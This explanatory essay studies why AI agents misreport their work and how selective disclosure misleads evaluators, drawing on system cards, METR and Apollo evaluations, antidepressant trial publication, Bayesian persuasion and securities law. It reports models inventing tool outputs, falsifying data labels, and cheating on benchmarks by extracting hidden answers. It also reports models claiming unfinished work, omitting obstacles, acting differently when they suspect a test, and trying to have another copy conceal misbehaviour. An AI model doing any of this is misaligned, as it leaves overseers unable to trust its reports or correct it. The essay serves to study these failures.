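### Traps and ordinary work

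A simple way to provoke a false report is to give a model a task that needs a tool it does not have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for requests beyond the model's abilities or tools. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in only 26.0 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.5 in 35.1 per cent. Both often wrote out a fake command and result, as if a real database had answered. Mythos Preview avoided invention in 84.8 per cent of cases, saying instead that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

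OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test with a broken search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In a test on coding tasks, Sol made misleading claims in its final message four times as often as Astra, including false claims that it had completed an action, verified a result or kept working in the background. OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to elicit dishonesty and left out the instructions its products use to prevent dishonesty, so users cannot infer from the ratios how often to expect a false report.

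Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave a near-final version of Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The task was one of six environments that Apollo designed to bring out deception and sabotage.

OpenAI replays real past conversations to estimate how models behave outside tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It keeps everything up to the last turn and has the new model write that turn again. A second model imitates the tools' replies, and a monitor looks for misbehaviour. Before releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used this method to predict how often it would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including lying about tools. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to The Daily Pac, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated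 as 15 or 6.67. The worst estimates were off by a factor of about ten.

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, and a monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking.

| Test | Built to provoke? | Runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
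| False data labels (Apollo Research) | Yes | 100 for Sol, 10,000 for Astra | 36% | 0.17% |
| Misbehaviour of grade 1 or 2 (OpenAI) | No | 54,218 each | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Misbehaviour of grade 3 or above (OpenAI) | No | 54,218 each | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The two lower rows cover more than false reports, since the monitor checks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. But the card lists overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples of minor misbehaviour, and flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both fell. Minor misbehaviour still appeared in about one task in seven.

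The trend also depends on the kind of work. In replayed ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had completed about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a statistical test that would flag one in ten unchanged categories by chance, so this decrease is only moderately certain. In replayed coding work, Sol committed more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed this suspicion about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones. For Astra, however, the monitor found it in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced this suspicion in 41.1 or 50.6 per cent of samples,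 depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence about Astra, both because of this suspicion and because it had only three days for testing.

### METR's three estimates

The independent evaluator METR (2026) met a different form of the problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. To find a model's 50 per cent time horizon, METR gives it software tasks, records how long each one takes a skilled person, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. The usual set contains more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

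METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. An automatic scorer can't distinguish an answer obtained this way from one the model worked out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and METR's estimate depended on how it treated those attempts.

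| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows how the rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves four without cheating, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent, so the model's horizon is below 20 hours. If METR discards the three cheating attempts, the model succeeds in four out of seven, or 57 per cent, and its horizon is above 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent. Long tasks are scarce, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. Discarding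 the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

All three rows also depend on how accurately METR identified cheating. If one of the four solutions counted as honest in the example were an undetected cheat, the true success rate under the strictest rule would be 30 per cent, not 40. An evaluator who misses cheating therefore overestimates the model, even when counting every detected case as a failure. Mistaking honest work for cheating leads to an underestimate.

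METR considers none of the three figures robust. It says it based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. According to METR, the understanding was that the review would only protect confidential material, and the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone.

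Rates of cheating vary a great deal between models and tests. The Decoder reported that in 2025 METR found cheating in about 1 to 2 per cent of test cases for OpenAI's o3, during a three-week evaluation before the model's release. More recently, the startup Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios on a range of released models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that works around a scoring system does not necessarily lie to a person about it, but a person who sees only the score is misled in much the same way.

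### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model described its own work. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on how it communicates to the user "about the type of work it’s done". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model was not honest with testers about which actions it had and had not performed.

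The press accounts, which all draw on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, give no rates or numbers of runs. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the newspaper that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. It is unclear whether those evaluations were designed to provoke false reports. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete.

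### Mistake, habit or plan

A false report can be an honest mistake, a habit that training rewarded, or part of a plan to mislead the reader.

An agent makes an honest mistake when its information is wrong. For example, a command may finish without an error message although it changed nothing, and the agent then reports success. An agent making honest mistakes should also sometimes report failure when the work succeeded. Showing it the missing output should be enough to correct the mistake.

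An agent can develop a habit of misreporting its work even when it has the right information. Training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete, as it rewarded the robot hand for hovering. The errors would then tend to overstate success and appear even when little was at stake. They should become rarer once training stops rewarding them.

An agent with a plan uses a false report to achieve another goal, such as avoiding correction. We would expect such an agent to tailor the report to the reader, stick to its story when questioned, and behave better when it expects someone to check.

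If the monitor understood the model's reasoning correctly, the false claim about the equation was not an honest mistake. But the model revealed that the claim was false as soon as someone challenged it, which fits a habit better than a plan. OpenAI found another sign of habit when it tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would promise to keep working after a conversation ended, which it could not do. The model rarely made such a promise, but when it did, it had often planned in its reasoning to avoid one and then made a subtle one in its answer anyway.

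OpenAI suspects that serious misbehaviour in Sol's coding work increased partly because the model was more persistent, and it found the effect stronger when instructions emphasised persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement on laziness fits the same pattern, since a model that learns to finish tasks may also learn to say that it has finished them. This explanation is a guess, and an agent that works longer also has more chances to make honest mistakes.

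There is also some evidence of planned deception, though much less. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that the most common failures in deployed models were simple ones, such as pretending to have completed a task. It contrasted these with a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that from outside he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more successful. In the 54,218 replayed tasks, neither Sol nor Astra received a flag of grade 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. However, the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by a model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which a habit of sounding successful does not easily explain.

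Carelessness alone also does not easily explain Apollo's false labels. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at its earlier rate. The falsification therefore depended on what the model had read about the consequences. In some follow-up conversations without such a clear explanation for its behaviour, Astra repeated false claims to a human or held back a correction. However, an explanation of possible harm might simply make a model check its work more carefully, so the absence of false labels in those runs does not establish that Astra had a plan.

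Asking the model afterwards can help identify honest mistakes. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it had broken the rules. On five tests for invented facts, it invented something and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9 per cent. A model can confess only to an error it has information about, so an agent that admits it never ran a test presumably had that information when it wrote the summary. But the model also confessed to inventions it had not made in 11 per cent of cases. More than a fifth of its confessions were therefore false, so a confession still needs checking against the record of what the agent did.

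Anthropic has studied a related approach, in which researchers try to make a model more honest and compare its new statements with its original ones. The study treats a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Of the methods Anthropic tried, training on general examples that discourage deception and giving instructions that encourage honesty worked best. If the more honest version describes the same task correctly, the original probably had the information to do so too. This would rule out an honest mistake, but it would not show whether the agent misreported out of habit or as part of a plan, because it has the information in both cases.

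Researchers can separate those two by changing the reward, the reader or the chance of a check, and seeing which change affects the reports. The chain of thought may also show whether the agent had a plan. OpenAI says it is often impossible to tell an honest mistake from a strategic one by actions alone. It also says Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's did.

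The improvement from Sol to Astra is hard to interpret for the same reason. After OpenAI changed how it graded the model during training, false reports fell on its tests, including in situations unlike those in training, as one would expect if the habit of false reporting had weakened. But METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model's written output showed suspicion of a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer grade 3 flags than Sol. This favours a real improvement, although it does not rule out unwritten suspicion.

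According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause for GPT-6.1 Astra and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, where OpenAI says both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Training that penalises only false statements would not prevent such omissions, since every sentence in the report can still be true.

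## Choosing which true facts to show

Selective disclosure means presenting only true facts, chosen for their effect on what the reader believes. It is usually hard to measure how much this misleads people, because the reader has no list of what the author left out. Antidepressant trials are an exception. The US drug regulator holds results from trials that never appeared in a journal, so researchers have been able to compare the published results with a fuller record.

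### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

A company that wants to sell a drug must register every trial it intends to rely on with the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must also state in advance how it will analyse the data, and then report the results of that analysis. Publishing the trial in a medical journal is a separate step. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

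The FDA called a trial positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main measure the company had chosen beforehand. It judged 38 trials positive and 24 negative. The researchers classed the other 12 as questionable, for example because the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several others.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article found |
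|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51, of which 48 (94 per cent) reported success. In the FDA's files, 51 per cent of the trials were positive.

Eleven of those articles were misleading. The drug had failed on the main measure in each trial, but the article presented some other, favourable result as the main one. Nine of them didn't mention the failure at all. Ignoring these eleven would hardly have helped a doctor. The other 40 articles agreed with the FDA and described the outcomes of their own trials correctly. But 37 of them, or 93 per cent, reported success, so together they still gave the wrong impression of the drugs.

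The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The researchers measured this by effect size, the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap comes from missing trials, and the other 0.04 from how journals reported the published ones.

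A new trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drug's effect would need about 93 patients per group if the effect were 0.41, but about 163 if it were 0.31. A researcher who trusted the journals would therefore recruit too few patients, and might get a negative result from a drug that works. Turner and colleagues stress that each of the 12 drugs did beat placebo once they combined its trials, so the doctor would have been right that the drugs worked but would have overestimated how well.

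Nobody knows who kept the missing trials out of the journals. Companies and authors may not have submitted them, editors may have rejected them, or both. The researchers may also have counted as missing a few trials that appeared only in articles covering several trials. As with the robot hand, nobody needs to have planned the result. If each author and editor merely finds a success more interesting than a failure, the reader gets the same biased selection.

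Selection can also happen inside an article. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and journals published 25 of these. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the article omitted or demoted an unfavourable outcome. Another five reported their negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment was effective. A doctor who read only the abstracts of the 77 published trials would have found 10 unfavourable ones.

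### Why silence should give the secret away

A careful reader may be able to correct for selective disclosure. Companies like to publish good news, so a missing result is probably bad news, and the reader can lower their estimate accordingly. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed a sender who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Under certain conditions, a reader who reasons this way makes withholding useless.

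Suppose a company has run a drug trial whose result is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Readers know the company has the result. The company can publish it or say nothing, and it wants readers to think as highly of the drug as possible. Readers at first treat a silent company as average, and then notice which companies are silent.

| Readers' estimate of a silent company | Results that companies publish | Results that they withhold | True average of the withheld results |
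|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |

At first only companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The silent companies then average 2, and once readers realise this, a company with a 3 does better to publish. That lowers the average of the rest to 1.5, which gives a company with a 2 a reason to publish too. In the end only a company with the worst result stays silent, so readers can work out every company's result even if no law compels disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling.

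The antidepressant trials did not unravel, possibly because they did not meet the argument's conditions. The most obvious condition is that readers know the evidence exists. Suppose that half of all companies have run no trial, that readers can't tell which, and that a drug without a trial is worth 3 on average. Companies with a result of 1 or 2 can now stay silent, and readers can't distinguish them from companies without a trial. Readers who reason perfectly value a silent company's drug at about 2.6, so companies with a 3 or better still publish. A drug with a result of 1 looks 1.6 points better than it is, while a drug without a trial is underestimated by 0.4 on average. Readers' estimates are still right on average, but readers can no longer infer from a company's silence that its result was bad.

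Doctors were in roughly this position before public registers of trials existed. Registration became a requirement for clinical trials around 2005, and a 2007 US law made companies report results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Articles correctly reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, whereas they had correctly reported only about one in ten of the older negative or questionable trials. The exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

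We can't credit the improvement to registration alone, because the newer trials also had about three times as many patients. But the remaining gaps fit the theory. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs. Two were positive and five were negative. Journals published the two positive ones. The 2022 paper lists no public registry number for any of the other five, so a doctor who checked the registers would not have known to ask about them.

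The sender must also be able to prove good news. A company with a good trial result can always avoid suspicion by publishing it. The agent in the installation log had no such proof when it sensibly stopped after the drivers, so suspicion of silent logs counted against it unfairly.

The cost of publishing can also interrupt the process. If publishing costs the equivalent of one point, a company with a 2 gains nothing by revealing it, because doing so raises its valuation by at most one point, from 1 to 2. Readers must also know whether the sender wants to be rated high or low. When a student withholds an exam mark, readers can't tell whether the student did badly or did well and wants to stay in an easier class.

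Even when all of this holds, readers have to infer that withheld information is unfavourable, and senders have to expect them to. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback.

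The researchers also asked the players what they believed. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was largely in believing that silent senders had better news than they did. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Senders withheld bad news because they correctly expected receivers to judge silence too generously. In the invented example, if readers kept valuing silence at 2.5, companies with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent and look one point better than their true average of 1.5.

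The qualification about feedback matters for anyone who judges work from a selection of it. A player who guesses too high, learns the true number and plays again can become more suspicious, but a doctor seldom finds out what an unpublished trial contained. The people who rated the robot hand also lacked this feedback, since nobody showed them the ball from another side after each click. Experience alone would therefore not make such evaluators suspicious enough.

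### A prosecutor who may not hide anything

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selective disclosure can work even on readers who know what evidence exists and are not too trusting. In its example, the judge reasons perfectly, and the prosecutor must report everything he finds and controls only what he investigates.

Thirty per cent of the defendants who come before the judge are guilty, and both she and the prosecutor know this. She wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds the two mistakes equally. She therefore convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence and, by assumption, also when the two are equally likely. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The judge knows what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report the full results.

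Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30 per cent of them. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation, which flags every guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 3/7 of the 70 who are innocent, which is another 30. The judge sees 60 flagged defendants and knows that half of them are guilty. The probability of guilt, given a flag, is

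0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

The fraction 3/7 is the largest at which the judge still convicts flagged defendants. If the investigation flagged innocent defendants more often, a flag would mean a probability of guilt below 0.5, and the judge would acquit everyone. If it flagged them less often, the prosecutor would win fewer convictions.

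The only constraint on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the belief she started with. Here she ends up certain of innocence in 40 per cent of cases and puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in the other 60 per cent, which averages to her initial 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5). He cannot make her think defendants guiltier on average, but he can choose how her doubts are distributed across cases. She would have acquitted the 40 unflagged defendants anyway, so he loses nothing by making her certain of their innocence. This allows her belief in the guilt of the other 60 to rise just enough for her to convict them.

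Such a gain is quite common. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can benefit whenever he has some possible piece of news he would want to share and the receiver strictly prefers her current choice to every alternative, so that a belief slightly less favorable to him would not change what she does. The second condition almost always holds when the receiver chooses among a limited number of actions, such as pass or fail.

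Requiring the prosecutor to report his results does little to constrain him. *Bayesian Persuasion* also considers a version in which he may withhold results but cannot fake them, and the judge knows which investigation he ran. The possible outcomes are the same. This is unravelling again, because the judge would assume that a withheld result was unfavourable to the prosecution. Being free to lie would not help the prosecutor against this judge either, since the paper proves that no other form of communication between the two would give him a larger gain.

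Prosecutors in the United States have a real duty of this sort. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A prosecutor bent on conviction would willingly hand over the evidence against the accused, so all the evidence he has gathered comes out. But neither the law nor his own interest requires him to order a test that might clear the defendant. An unexpected witness could still weaken his case, because he would have to disclose any material evidence from the witness that favoured the defendant.

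The same holds for drug trials. Universal registration and publication would solve the problem that the 2008 study documented, but a company would still decide which trials to run, what dose to use and what to compare the drug with. An AI agent could also be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30 per cent of the programs it writes work, and it chooses the test whose results a reviewer will see. It could choose a test that all the working programs and 3/7 of the broken ones pass. A reviewer who accepts any program at least as likely to work as not would then accept 60 per cent of all the programs, even if the agent reported every result accurately.

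### Whether the judge is wronged

When the judge thinks a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, she is right, since half of the flagged defendants are guilty. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the research that followed, describes beliefs of this kind as well calibrated. On Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which requires false beliefs, the prosecutor does not deceive anyone.

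She has a better complaint about what the investigation is worth to her. The following figures are for 100 defendants.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The prosecutor's evidence changes her verdict in 60 cases but does not make her right more often. She now wrongly convicts 30 innocent people instead of wrongly acquitting 30 guilty ones, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

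One reply is that she has lost nothing either. She is right 70 times in 100 with or without him, she knew how he had chosen the investigation, and she was free to ignore it. Whether that settles the matter depends on what he owes her. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a soft drink maker that runs a public taste test, and few people would say that the firm owes its customers the most informative test possible. A public prosecutor investigates on behalf of a court that cannot investigate for itself, so the judge can reasonably expect him to try to find the truth. By that standard, she has lost 30 correct verdicts. The 30 innocent people she convicts have a stronger complaint than she does, and it does not depend on whether she was deceived.

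Knowing the system's policy would have protected the evaluators of the robot hand and the installation log, at least on average. In this example, the judge knows the prosecutor's policy, but the prosecutor still gets the verdicts he wants because he chose what she would remain uncertain about.

The judge could protect herself by committing in advance to a stricter standard. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in at most 0.3 / t of cases, or one case in three when t is 0.9. His best investigation then flags only about 3 innocent people in every 100 defendants, and she reaches the right verdict about 97 times. The standard works only if he believes she will keep to it. A judge who minds both mistakes equally would be tempted to convict a defendant who is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, and a prosecutor who foresaw this would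 go back to the imprecise investigation.

Another protection is to avoid a sharp threshold. Suppose the prosecutor earned a score equal to the judge's probability of guilt, instead of 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. His average score would then be 0.3 with no investigation, a perfect one or the imprecise one (0.6 × 0.5), so he would gain nothing by choosing between them. A court has to reach a verdict, but someone who rates an AI system's work can often give a graded score. A graded score removes the incentive to choose a favorable test only if the rater's probabilities are sound and the reward rises in a straight line with them. It also doesn't reward the system for choosing the test that reveals the most.

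Controlling people's information in this way does not always mistreat them. Kamenica describes a model of speed traps by the economist Edward Lazear. Suppose the police can patrol 20 of 100 miles of road, and drivers obey the limit only where they think the chance of a patrol is at least 50 per cent. If the police choose the miles at random, drivers put the chance at 20 per cent everywhere and speed on every mile. If the police always patrol the same 20 miles, drivers slow down only there. If the police announce that each day they will patrol 20 miles chosen at random from a particular 40, the chance on each of those miles is 50 per cent, and drivers slow down on all 40. The calculation is the same as in the prosecutor example, with 0.2 / 0.5 in place of 0.3 / 0.5. Drivers have less reason to object than the judge does, because nobody expects the police to help people speed without being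 caught.

The person's aims do not change in either case. Kamenica separates three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making something easier to do, and changing their information. The prosecutor changes only the judge's information. He does not bribe or frighten her, and she weighs guilt against innocence at the end just as she did at the start.

### Silence and half-truths

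Courts have had to decide when leaving something out is misleading. American securities law distinguishes between saying nothing and telling only part of the truth, and the Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in bulk, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3 per cent. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined. Its share price fell by 41 per cent, and an investor, Moab, sued.

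Moab relied on two regulations. One requires companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income. The other, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids making untrue statements about material facts or leaving out a material fact needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. An appeals court had held that breaking the first could be enough to support a claim under the second.

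The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished a pure omission, where a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning, from a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, so someone who sues under it over a missing fact has to identify a statement which that fact's absence made misleading. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. Private investors can still sue over half-truths, and the regulator can still punish a company that fails to disclose required information.

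One of Moab's arguments, which the US government also made, resembles the reasoning behind unravelling. Investors know that companies must report important trends, so when a company reports none, a reasonable investor concludes that there are none. On this view, saying nothing about a trend is itself misleading. The Court answered that this interpretation would ignore the words "statements made" in the rule and turn a law against fraud into a disclosure requirement.

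In the Grossman and Milgrom model, disclosure is voluntary and readers take silence for bad news. When the law requires disclosure, readers who expect companies to obey take silence for good news, and a company that breaks the law benefits from their trust. An unenforced duty to disclose could therefore leave readers worse informed than no duty, because without one they would have been suspicious of silence.

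The antidepressant studies contain both types of omission. A trial that no journal published resembles a pure omission. An article that presents a favourable secondary result as the main one, and leaves out the failure, is close to a half-truth. By the rough division above, the missing trials accounted for more of the exaggeration, so a rule that banned only half-truths would have left most of it in place. This is only an analogy, because the rule concerns the sale of shares.

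It is also hard to say when a half-truth is misleading, because every statement leaves something out. According to *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach*, a note on the case by the law firm Kramer Levin, the Court declined to give guidance on this or on what counts as a statement made. The language model that Wen and colleagues trained to argue about long passages sometimes quoted real fragments that favoured the wrong answer. A fair argument for the right answer would also have quoted fragments, and the two arguments differ only in whether the rest of the passage supports them.

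Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. The usual example is a seller who, asked whether a car has had engine trouble, replies that it started perfectly this morning. This answer makes the buyer less likely to ask again. Silence would probably have made the buyer suspicious, which is the reaction unravelling depends on. A true but partial answer can therefore mislead more effectively than silence, because it hides that something is missing.

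An AI agent's report on its own work is nearly always open to this problem, since the agent has to say something when it finishes. If it ran five tests and two failed, "three tests passed" is true, but most readers would take it to mean that nothing failed. A fixed form could expose the omission. If every report had to state how many tests the agent planned and ran, and how many passed and failed, readers would notice a missing number and know to ask about it. Trial registers do the same for medicine, but in both cases the people or agents doing the work still choose which tests to plan.

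## An assistant that withholds information to help

The prosecutor in the court example could exploit the judge's doubts because he wanted convictions and she wanted correct verdicts. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI assistant that wants exactly what a person wants would ever reduce what she observes. They find that it sometimes would when it knows something it cannot tell her, when it needs to find out what she prefers, or when she makes worse decisions with more information.

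### One goal and two views of the world

A partially observable assistance game has two players, a person and an AI assistant. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what it depends on. For example, she may prefer one kind of computer, and the assistant has to learn this from what she does. Each player sees only part of the state and can change the state or what the other sees. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair earns a higher average reward.

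One of the paper's examples reverses the installation-log example, in which training rewarded an agent for hiding error messages. Here the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment would average −0.5, so she skips it and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. The assistant receives her actual reward rather than her impression of it, so its best policy is to reveal errors.

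Emmons and colleagues define what it means to reduce someone's information using a comparison that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing the state. Anyone with a temperature in degrees can turn it into "warm" or "cold", but nobody can recover the degrees from "warm", so the temperature in degrees is strictly more informative. Many signals, such as the readings from a thermometer and a rain gauge, can't be ranked this way because each provides information the other lacks.

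An action counts as observation interference if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gave the person a strictly more informative signal. So an assistant that blocks a camera while carrying a box past it does not interfere if it had no other route. The definition ignores what the person already knows, so stopping her from seeing which version of Linux her computer runs can count as interference even if she has already seen it and loses nothing. The paper's appendix lists this as a minor flaw that does not affect the results.

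When someone decides alone and reasons perfectly, extra information can never make her worse off on average, because she can ignore it. Theorem 4.2 extends this to assistance games in which the assistant has no private information, meaning the person's own observations determine everything the assistant sees. Such a game always has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering action. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start from an optimal pair with interference and replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The person can then simulate the missing noise herself and act on the noisy signal, which earns the same reward as before.

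### Hiding versions that will not work

The argument fails when the assistant has private information, because the person may then learn something from the interference itself. Suppose she asks her computer for a list of available CUDA versions. Of the ten versions that exist, some are available and some are compatible with her other software, but only the assistant can see which are compatible. It cannot message her and can only remove versions from the list. She then picks a version to install and scores 1 point if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

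The assistant has 1,024 possible actions, one for each set of versions it could remove, and all but one of them interfere. Its best policy is to remove exactly the incompatible versions, so that anything the person picks from the list will work. The paper assumes that at least one version works and that all combinations satisfying this are equally likely. Under these assumptions, the person would pick a working version from the full list only about 53 per cent of the time.

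She doesn't need to know about the filter to benefit from it. Emmons and colleagues say that a person observes naively if she acts as though nobody had interfered with what she sees. For example, someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer assumes that the temperature is 37 degrees and does not look for a message in the number. A naive reader of the filtered list will always install a working version. She may wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable, which does no harm here but could if she wanted an old version for another purpose.

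If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it would have no need to hide the others. Theorem 4.5 shows that when the assistant has an unlimited channel to her, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it takes no interfering action and she observes naively. The theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. Real messages take time to read, and she may not understand an explanation of why seven versions conflict with a particular library. The paper therefore predicts that interference will matter in practice even for assistants that can send text.

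### A false menu

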